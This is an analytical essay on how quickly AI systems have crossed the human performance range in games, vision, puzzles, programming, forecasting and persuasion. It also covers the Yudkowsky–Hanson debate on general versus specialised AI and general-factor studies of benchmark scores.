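In Go, a beginner ranks at 30 kyu and the best professionals at 9 dan. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki that programs had passed beginners by 1987. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Three games are weak evidence of which player was stronger, but by October a newer version was beating the May version in 89 games out of 100, or odds of about eight to one. Even if Ke Jie had been an eight-to-one favourite in May, the October version would have been his equal. Programs therefore took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go.

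AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* puts the crossing at about 38 years. Arthur Samuel showed his program on television in 1956, and in 1962 it beat a man who later became champion of Connecticut. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer, so Chinook had only matched the best human. The strictest end date is 2007, when researchers worked out how to play draughts without ever losing, and using it would make the crossing 51 years.

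In chess and draughts, programs took much longer to cross the human range than to reach it, contrary to the classical picture. The first complete chess program may have played like a beginner, and draughts programs reached that level within a few years. Part of the reason is probably that human beginners are close to the bottom of the scale, so a chess program that merely follows the rules isn't far behind a new player.

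The records for the other games cover less of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a survey of five skills, gives 18 years for limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. This period leaves out the lower half of the range because developers tested their poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs.

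*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates the crossing from the video game's release in 1998 to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0, a span of about 20 years. It starts at the release because people who write StarCraft bots told AI Impacts that a bot could beat a new player from the beginning. However, AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II, and its opponent had finished around 13th in that year's championship circuit.

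Many observers complained that AlphaStar had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human can, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly right. DeepMind limited a later version to 22 actions every five seconds. According to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, that version outperformed 99.8% of players, which still left it short of the best human.

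### Photographs and eye scans

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a program gets five guesses at each photograph's label. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses the median score of five volunteers, 81%, as the beginner's level. AlexNet, a neural network, passed that level in 2012 with 84.7%. The upper level is the 94.9% scored by one person who had studied many of the categories. A network from Microsoft scored 95.5% in 2015, three years after AlexNet.

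Image recognition fits the classical picture much better than the board games do, because researchers had worked on it for at least 14 years before AlexNet. But the upper end of the human range is doubtful. The trained person labelled 1,500 photographs, so chance could easily have moved their 5.1% error rate by half a point, which is nearly the whole gap between the person and the network. Hardly anyone practises ImageNet, and a more dedicated person might do better. The crossing was also fast, at four years, by the definition in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which sets a tougher standard of half the trained person's error rate. That definition also uses a different beginner's level and starts a year later.

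AI progressed more slowly at detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients a test catches, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, defines expert level as the average of 14 eye doctors, which is 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A program from 1996 was already close, with 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity. Google matched a group of eight eye doctors in late 2016, with 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity. Johnson gives the duration as about ten years, but her dates are twenty years apart. By either figure, AI took a long time to cover a small stretch near the top of the range.

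Results like Google's may not carry over to ordinary clinics. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans. The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most of them did no better than human graders.

### Grid puzzles

Few of the newer tests have human scores for both ends of the range, but ARC-AGI-2 has one for the middle. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

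ARC Prize (2025) tested more than 400 people on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark and reported an average score of 60%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. They treat anything below 5% as noise. The following February, Land (2026) reported an AI score of 72.9% in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. In nine months, AI had gone from near zero to above the human average.

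Land's system collects up to 29 answers from several models, which work from text, pictures or computer code. A model then reads the reasoning behind all the answers and chooses among them. The best single models scored about 54% at the time, still below the average person by ARC Prize's figure. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on LessWrong, puts the average person's score on the leaderboard's puzzles at 53% or lower, because about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. By that figure, the best single models had just passed the average person.

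The human average could understate people's ability. People had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each solved puzzle, so they could earn more by skipping the hard ones. Chollet and colleagues also give averages of 62%, 66% and 75%, depending on which puzzles and attempts they count. Land's system would score slightly below the 75% average, although that average probably includes many of the easier training puzzles.

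The "human panel" score of 100% on the leaderboard means that at least two people solved each puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the designers removed puzzles that failed this condition. Nobody is known to have solved the whole set, so over the nine months AI went past the average person, but not demonstrably past the best.

### Programming contests and forecasts

Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, rates its competitors much as chess players are rated. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) rates several models on these contests. In the second division, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 593, a very low rating, and OpenAI's o4-mini, released less than a year later, scored 2,174. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) places a rating of 2,092 at the 96th percentile of competitors and 2,214 at the 98th.

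These percentiles depend heavily on the contest. The rating of o4-mini falls from 2,235 in educational rounds to 1,840 in rounds that combine the top two divisions. The percentiles also depend on the other competitors. OpenAI's o1-ioi, a model with extra training in programming, reached the 98th percentile on Codeforces but only the 49th at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it competed against some of the world's best school-age programmers.

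The Brier score measures forecasting accuracy as the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), Schoenegger and Park found in 2023 that GPT-4 did not do significantly better than always answering 50% in a live tournament. On ForecastBench, a later test, leading models scored 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see a crowd's forecast. The general public scored about 0.121, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in prediction tournaments, scored 0.096. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench.

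So AI went from guessing to roughly the level of excellent forecasters in about two years. Their scores were statistically indistinguishable, but the test may have been too small to detect a real difference, and ForecastBench's developers call the benchmark relatively easy. But the result is more impressive because the human score was the median of about eight superforecasters on each question, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast.

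### Persuasion

Persuasion is the clearest recent case of AI beating the best available humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a political position, discuss it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rate it again. On a 100-point scale, ordinary people shifted opinions 4.7 points more than a chat about another topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them 8.3 points more than that chat did, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the elite debaters.

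The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement, and AI still led by 4.1. No individual persuader had an estimated effect above AI's average of 13.9. The coached debaters were 54% of the way from ordinary people to AI, so the human range is fairly wide here too, as it was in chess on the Elo scale.

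AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. People in the experiment could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

Yet AI's advantage seems to come from speed, as AlphaStar's did. The AI models answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it tied with the coached debaters. People will usually face the fast version, so the advantage matters in practice, but the experiment doesn't show that AI chooses better arguments. Five to ten months later, the opinion shift produced by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders was no longer detectable.

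Nobody has dated when AI entered the human range in persuasion, so the crossing time is unknown. Hackenburg and colleagues say only that early AI systems were about as persuasive as an average person.

### A rise without a human scale

Over a comparable period, scores rose most steeply on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI corrected the set between the two results and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections alone can't explain so large a rise.

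We still can't call those 14 months a crossing time, because we don't know where people fall on the scale. A model at 5% may already have been ahead of nearly everyone, including many mathematicians who work in other fields. The top of the range is just as unclear. A brilliant mathematician might solve only the problems in her own area, while a team of specialists with several months might solve almost all of them. AI may have covered most of the human range in those 14 months or only a small part of it, depending on who counts as the best human.

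### Have crossings become faster?

| Skill | Starting level | Final level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the best human, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Retinopathy | Just below experts, 1996 | Level with experts, 2016 | About 20 years |
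| Limit poker | Above average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | One trained person, 2015 | 3 years |
| Forecasting | No better than guessing, 2023 | Level with superforecasters on one test, 2025 | About 2 years |
| Codeforces | Very low rating, 2024 | Top 4% of competitors, 2025 | Less than a year |
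| ARC-AGI-2 | Practically zero, May 2025 | Above average, February 2026 | 9 months |
| Persuasion by text | Average person, undated | Above champion debaters, 2026 | Unknown |

The times get much shorter towards the bottom of the table, but the entries there also cover less of the human range. Only the board games run from a beginner to the best human. Limit poker and forecasting are perhaps the best pair to compare, since both end near the top of the range. Poker took 18 years from an above-average start, while forecasting took about two years from a weaker start, which is a large difference even allowing for an easy test.

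The choice of starting date can make a crossing look faster than it was. ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles, came out in 2019. The best score on it was 20% in 2020 and about 34% in early 2024. Late that year a preview version of o3 reached 76%, above the human average of 64.2% on a similar set. ARC Prize then released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder puzzles and leaves out the kinds that simple search programs could solve. Scores started again near zero. If both sets test the same skill, AI took about six years to get from 20% on the easier puzzles to above the human average on the harder ones. ARC-AGI-3, which uses games, has since added another possible starting date.

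AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself within hours to play chess better than any human. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* rejects this as evidence of a fast crossing because chess programs had reached the level of weak humans decades earlier. That objection is right about how long developers need to cross the human range. But the hours of self-play may be a better guide to how long a crossing takes once developers have found a good general method and apply it to a new skill.

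Spending explains some of the recent speed. The o3 preview cost about $200 for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, and a version that cost an estimated $20,000 a puzzle scored 88%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, Land's system cost $38.99 a puzzle, compared with $17 for a human tester. But between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold and made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. Scores jumped only when systems began to search for answers or adapt while working on each puzzle. And by the time single models reached the human average on ARC-AGI-2, one of them cost only $1.90 a puzzle. The crossing was still fast, even if money sped it up. The cost matters more for predicting whether the next one will be as fast, since budgets can't grow a hundredfold every few years for long.

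The choice of cases is a more serious problem. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists only five skills besides its general page on human intelligence, and four of them are games. Any list of finished crossings also leaves out slow ones that began recently, because they are still under way. A crossing that began in 2023 can be in the table only if it took about three years or less, whereas one that began in 1957 could have taken half a century. For example, AI took 14 years to get from a beginner's level to an average person's at text summarization, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. AI has not yet crossed the human range on the at-a-glance visual questions that GPT-6 Astra fails.

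Even so, crossings have probably become faster, at least for skills that models can practise and computers can score. The jump on Codeforces is hard to explain by the choice of test, because people had been competing there for years before language models arrived. The size of the speedup is uncertain. To find out, researchers would have to choose a set of skills in advance, measure weak, average and excellent people on each, and keep every skill on the list no matter how long AI took to master it.

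## Did one general system arrive, or many specialised ones?

Yudkowsky expected that a machine with a general enough way of learning would master any field it had material for. Hanson doubted that anyone would find such a method. He thought a mind was more like a city, which works well because people have got thousands of details right. In a 2010 post included in his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson mocked the idea that someone could discover a deep theory of cities and use it to design one worth trillions.

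In 2008, Hanson defended Cyc, an AI project in which Douglas Lenat and his team were writing down common sense by hand as a huge network of logically connected facts. Lenat believed that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson wrote that if Lenat was even roughly right, other serious projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge. He predicted that AI would be able to use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that just feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

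Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had almost no real knowledge. He suggested replacing every English word in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc would have only a little counting and logic left. Hanson objected that people couldn't hold a conversation either if someone scrambled all their words. Yudkowsky was criticising hand-written statements, and his criticism doesn't easily apply to models that learn from how people use words in billions of sentences.

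A decade later, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made a forecast closer to Hanson's. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected AI to develop as a growing range of services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. One service would be developing new services, so the range could eventually cover every task. In an EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

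Drexler expected AI to become general, but he doubted that a single system would. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, which is why different people study them, and he thought different machines would specialise in them too. He found it hard to imagine what it could mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge.

Yet Drexler also noticed that a translation service would improve if it learned from very broad collections of text and picked up some psychology, history and chemistry. He expected the service to use this knowledge only for translating, but a model with that much background knowledge turned out to be useful for many other jobs.

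### How one model comes to cover many fields

Pretraining lowers a language model's average error. The error on each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that piece, so a probability of 10% means an error of 2.30, and 80% means an error of 0.22.

Knowing about law or biology helps a model do well on this formula, even though neither appears in it. A model that knows some contract law can better predict the last paragraph of a judgment, and one that can multiply can better predict the number after "17 × 24 =". Training therefore rewards any skill that makes some of the text easier to predict, and the reward depends on how often the skill is useful. A skill that raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 80% on one piece of text in a million lowers the average error by only about two millionths. A model may therefore need to be very large,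 and train on a lot of text, before it learns rarely used skills.

Some skills help a model predict almost any kind of text. Working out who "she" refers to, for example, helps with novels, court rulings and medical notes. Drexler's argument about chemistry and finance leaves out these shared skills. The two fields have little specialist knowledge in common, but people who write about them use the same language, much of the same common sense and some of the same arithmetic. A single network can learn these once and use them in both fields.

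The user still has to tell the model which task to do, but a few examples can be enough. Suppose the user writes the English names of two foods, each followed by its French name, and then writes "cheese". The most likely continuation is "fromage", so the model translates the word even though nobody built it to translate. If the user instead writes film reviews, each followed by "good" or "bad", the same model sorts reviews. This works because the training text is full of glossaries, lists and answer sheets, in which the beginning of a pattern helps to predict the rest. The model's weights don't change during this process. It is unclear how much the examples teach the model a new task, and how much they only show which of the tasks it can already do the user wants.

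### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this use of examples in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had 175 billion weights and had trained on about 300 billion pieces of text. It got 71.2% on a set of trivia questions when the prompt included some solved ones, and 64.3% when it didn't. The higher score matched or beat the scores of systems that were trained specifically for those questions and also couldn't look anything up. GPT-3 also added two-digit numbers perfectly, while a version with 13 billion weights got them right only about half the time.

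GPT-3 showed that one set of weights could do many kinds of task, though not all of them well. It got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right, and it did no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a DeepMind model that could chat, describe pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It had only 1.2 billion weights. The researchers turned words, images, button presses and joint movements into a single kind of sequence and trained the network to predict what an expert would do next. On more than 450 of 604 tasks, Gato got over halfway from the score of random actions to the expert's score.

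Gato is also good evidence for specialisation. It was general partly because people had already built hundreds of specialists for it to copy. Most of the experts it copied were programs that had each learned a single task, and in the Atari games they still played better than Gato did. Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of these games, while a model of the same size trained on Atari alone beat humans in 44.

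GPT-4 handled law, biology and programming without a separate specialist system for each. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes testing it on exams written for people, without training it for any particular exam. It scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam and the 99th in a semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad, and it solved 67% of a set of short programming problems. But its rating in Codeforces programming contests was below the 5th percentile. The bar exam result was probably less impressive than it looked. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the comparison group contained many people who had already failed the exam, and that GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile when compared with a more typical group.

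Since then, single models have become broader and better. GPT-6 Astra alone covers the Erdős problems, the at-a-glance visual questions and the ARC-AGI-3 games, though not equally well.

A single product can contain more than one model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used a router to send each request to a quick model or to a slower one that reasoned for longer. Drexler had described a similar system that matches tasks to services. But both GPT-5 models covered law, code and biology, so OpenAI had divided the work by difficulty rather than by field.

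### How much of Yudkowsky's forecast came true?

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) scored the old debate claim by claim, judging whether the next 15 years would have surprised a reader who believed Yudkowsky more than one who believed Hanson. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson did slightly better overall, though the result depends on how much weight each topic gets.

Yudkowsky predicted the breadth of AI well. He later said that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more than even he had argued it should. He remembered telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and design cars anyway. 1a3orn searched the book for this argument and couldn't find it. The book does contain a related claim, that an AI could hardly do biology research as well as people without a whole mind that could also learn other jobs. Yudkowsky compared an AI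 that could do only the research to a world economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers. He was clearly forecasting that AI would be broad, but not that a simple network would be enough.

He also expected a general system to need few new ideas and little computing power. He thought that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from something superhuman. By his rough estimate, a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human. The systems that became general took far more computing power to train than a desktop could supply. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which would have taken a 2008 desktop about 200,000 years, even at a generous 50 billion operations a second. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train.

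These numbers don't refute Yudkowsky. He was talking about what a good enough algorithm could do, and about running a mind, which takes far less computing than training one. But no one has found that algorithm, and 1a3orn argues that someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been astonished by how much progress came from bigger computers.

Some readers thought this was unfair. One argued that if you sent modern chips back to 2008, researchers would still have had to invent language models before they could make much use of the chips, but if you sent the research papers instead, they would have got quite far with the computers they had. The reader is right that ideas are valuable, but computing power would still have limited what researchers could do. Even with the GPT-3 paper, the fastest supercomputer of 2008 would have needed about ten years to train the model, though it could have trained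 smaller ones.

Another reader pointed out that a language model can run on a laptop. 1a3orn replied that the models small enough to do so were much worse than the best ones and couldn't keep learning over the long term. Yudkowsky's estimate was for a human-level mind, presumably one that could learn.

Yudkowsky's third expectation was that a good architecture could do without most of what people have learned. In 2017 he saw strong support for this in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed centuries of human play in three days without studying any human games. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly. DeepMind's next version, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go with one general algorithm, but it needed a separately trained network for each game.

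Language models became general by training on a large share of what people have written. 1a3orn notes that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 authors for the data section, more than for the architecture. A person can learn a new field from far less text, so these models are a poor example of the quick learner Yudkowsky had in mind. 1a3orn still calls this part of the debate unsettled, because some future system might rely less on human writing.

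### The case for Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky also reprint a 2011 summary in which Hanson forecast that the abilities of future superintelligences would "come mainly from vast mental content and computational resources". He expected new architecture to add only a little. That forecast describes the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 much better than any account based on ten insights, although the transformer, the network design behind both models, was an important idea.

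Hanson also expected AI designs to become more alike, as cars and computers had, so that one team's improvements would help everyone else. Yudkowsky thought the designs were too different for improvements to carry over. Most developers have since adopted the transformer for language, and many use it for images and speech as well, so a better transformer helps with all three. 1a3orn judges that Hanson was clearly right on this point.

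Several readers disagreed, saying that developers mostly train new models from scratch and can't easily combine the knowledge in two finished language models. Averaging the two models' weights sometimes works, but usually only if both started from the same partly trained network. The readers seem to be right about finished models. But methods do spread between companies, and this matters more for Hanson's main argument that no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

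Hanson was badly wrong about how the content would get into the machine. Language models learned from ordinary human writing and didn't need to import Cyc. By 2011 he had already conceded that Cyc might have the wrong content or format. One reader of the review thought his views implied that deep learning couldn't work, since every skill would need its own engineering. That may be too harsh, but his "pure fantasy" remark is hard to reconcile with GPT-4, even if GPT-4 fell well short of human-level intelligence.

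Specialised systems still lead in some fields. Stockfish plays far better chess than any language model playing without help. Biologists use programs such as DeepMind's AlphaFold to predict protein shapes, and weather services run neural networks trained on decades of weather records. Each of these systems has a narrow task and either plenty of suitable data or, in chess, an easy way to generate more. AlphaFold also supports Hanson's view of content, because it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out one at a time.

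Drexler can point to a division of labour inside general models. He cited a translation network from 2017 in which one component passes each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "experts". The experts came to specialise in different aspects of the text without anyone assigning them. Many large language models, including DeepSeek-V3, now use a similar design. But developers train the experts together as parts of one network, and there is no reason to expect each expert to cover a field such as law or biology. The design therefore supports Drexler's view that specialisation is useful, but not his doubt that one system could cover so many fields.

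Combining whole systems often helps too. On ARC-AGI-2, choosing among several models' answers beat the best single models. After GPT-4 came out, Drexler wrote a follow-up post, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, which restates his proposal that general intelligence is a property of flexible systems of services. A language model that runs Stockfish to find a chess move fits that forecast well. But he didn't expect the same model to also be able to explain the move, translate the explanation into French and draft the contract for the tournament.

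## Do a model's abilities rise together?

The second part of the generality claim is that one system's abilities will rise together. Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, but this is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems.

### How researchers look for a general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the general factor in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now apply the same analysis to language models, using benchmarks as the tests.

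Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale every column to have an average of zero and a spread of one, so that each test counts equally. Then they calculate the correlation between each pair of columns, which is 1 if the two rescaled scores always match and 0 if neither helps to predict the other. Finally, they find the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. If it explains 90% of the variance (a standard measure of how much scores differ), a single number per model captures nine-tenths of the differences in the table.

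The share of variance that the first component explains depends on the number of tests as well as the correlations between them. If every pair of n tests has a correlation of r, the share is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. When r is 0.5, that is 75% for two tests, 60% for five and 52.5% for twenty. A study with few tests will therefore tend to report a stronger general factor than a study with many.

Some researchers use factor analysis, a related method that sets aside the variance unique to each test, such as the effect of an odd question format. They may then report a factor's share of the shared variance, which is higher than its share of the total variance.

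### One factor or several?

Early studies disagreed about whether a model's abilities rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes three of them. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor among 591 models, and Ruan and colleagues found one dominant component among 77 models. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the disagreement between the first two studies as an example of how much such results depend on which models and tests researchers choose.

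Most later studies have found one large factor:

| Study | Models | Tests | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |

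For comparison, a general factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores. The models in these studies differ from each other much more than people do. Some are years older or many times smaller than others, and an old, small model is bad at nearly everything. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models have more general intelligence than people do.

Krakauer tried to correct for age by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so the improvement in models over time explains some of the factor but not most of it. Kearns corrected for size instead, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Neither correction removes the effect of money and skilled staff, which could make one company's model better than another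 company's model of the same age and size.

Kearns also found that the number of large factors depends on how the scores are scaled. On an ordinary percentage scale, a rise from 50% to 55% counts the same as a rise from 94% to 99%. When he stretched the scale near its top and near the level of guessing, the dominant factor split into two large ones, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. He describes the original factor as a proxy for size, but it split in almost the same way when he changed the scale and left size out of the analysis, so the change of scale seems to be responsible.

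Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variance in scores among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onward, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. The second figure comes from four models, which he says is too few to confirm a change.

He also subtracted the general factor and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten pairs of tests had negative correlations, and the average across all ten was −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation, but the subtraction alone would produce an average close to −0.25. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the factor, so each model's remainders add up to about zero, and one can be high only if others are low. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Models that were unusually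 good at competition mathematics for their overall level also tended to be unusually good at graduate-level science, and the same was true of school arithmetic and short programming tasks.

### What Epoch AI's index leaves out

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on the general factor to put models on one scale. It combines 39 benchmarks to compare models released so far apart that no single benchmark suits them all. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises with its capability along an S-shaped curve. For example, the expected score might be 50% for a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% for a model 10 points higher and 88% for one 20 points higher.

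A model's single ECI number predicts its scores on individual benchmarks well. Epoch AI also compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. But Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

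Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what the index misses. The first principal component explained only about half the variance in the benchmark data, much less than in Krakauer's five tests. A second component was borderline significant, and the rest were small enough to be noise. Models may still have other separate abilities, because a component stands out only when several tests share it. A skill that only one benchmark measures would look much like noise.

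Models with high scores on the second component are good at operating computers and doing simulated office work, but relatively bad at video questions and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, which is why Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on models that write code and carry out tasks, and that focus had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This is weak evidence that a model's strengths partly reflect what its developer worked on.

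### Why a strong general factor can hide an uneven profile

Suppose that three successive models take tests of skills A, B and C, and that people score 50 on each:

| | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C | Gap between best and worst skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60 | 30 | 5 | 55 |
| Second model | 75 | 45 | 10 | 65 |
| Third model | 90 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| People | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Every pair of skills has a correlation of exactly 1 across the models, and one factor explains all of the variance. Yet the third model is 40 points above people on skill A and 35 points below them on skill C. The gap between the models' best and worst skills has also grown, from 55 points to 75.

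The general factor can't show this because rescaling removes it. The scores on skills A and C both become −1, 0 and 1, even though the models are far better at A and improve three times as fast on it. The calculation also leaves out the human score of 50. If we add a person who scores 50 on everything as a fourth test-taker, the correlation between A and C falls from 1 to −0.56.

Real models may resemble this example. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* and found larger differences between cognitive abilities than between model families. Even large weaknesses barely affect the correlations between abilities across models if every model shares them.

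A general factor also covers only the skills that researchers test. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorted 15,934 research papers on language models into 14 areas of ability. More than a fifth of the papers directly studied reasoning, while six areas each appeared in fewer than 2%. If benchmarks are similarly concentrated, a factor that looks general may mostly describe mathematics, code, science and language.

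### Does the factor have a single cause?

Models might be good at many things because their developers could afford to work on each of them. Similarly, building a better airport doesn't improve a country's hospitals, but countries with good airports usually have good hospitals because rich countries can pay for both.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and need separate work, but developers improve them all because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

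Factor studies are especially bad at distinguishing these possibilities because the models they test aren't independent. Krakauer points out that developers train their models on overlapping internet text and try to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Many models are also closely related. According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept only 591 after removing redundant ones. He adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests.

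In the deep world, a developer could train a model on whatever is easiest to score, such as mathematics, and the model would also get better at persuasion and planning without separate training. In the contingent world, abilities might still rise together for years, but only while developers had the money and data to improve each one.

### Does training in mathematics improve anything else?

Experiments on a single model avoid some of these problems, because researchers can train it on one subject and test it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with about 14 billion weights. They trained it only on mathematics problems and compared two methods, imitation of a larger model's worked solutions and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

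| Average score on four tests each | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as code and science | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics, but imitation made it much worse at simple tasks. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 models that other developers had released. In most of the models that were good at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other areas, though they carried over better with reinforcement learning than with imitation. This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens solutions that the model can already produce, while imitation pushes it towards another model's way of writing. Consistent with this explanation,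 imitation changed the model's output probabilities more than reinforcement learning did.

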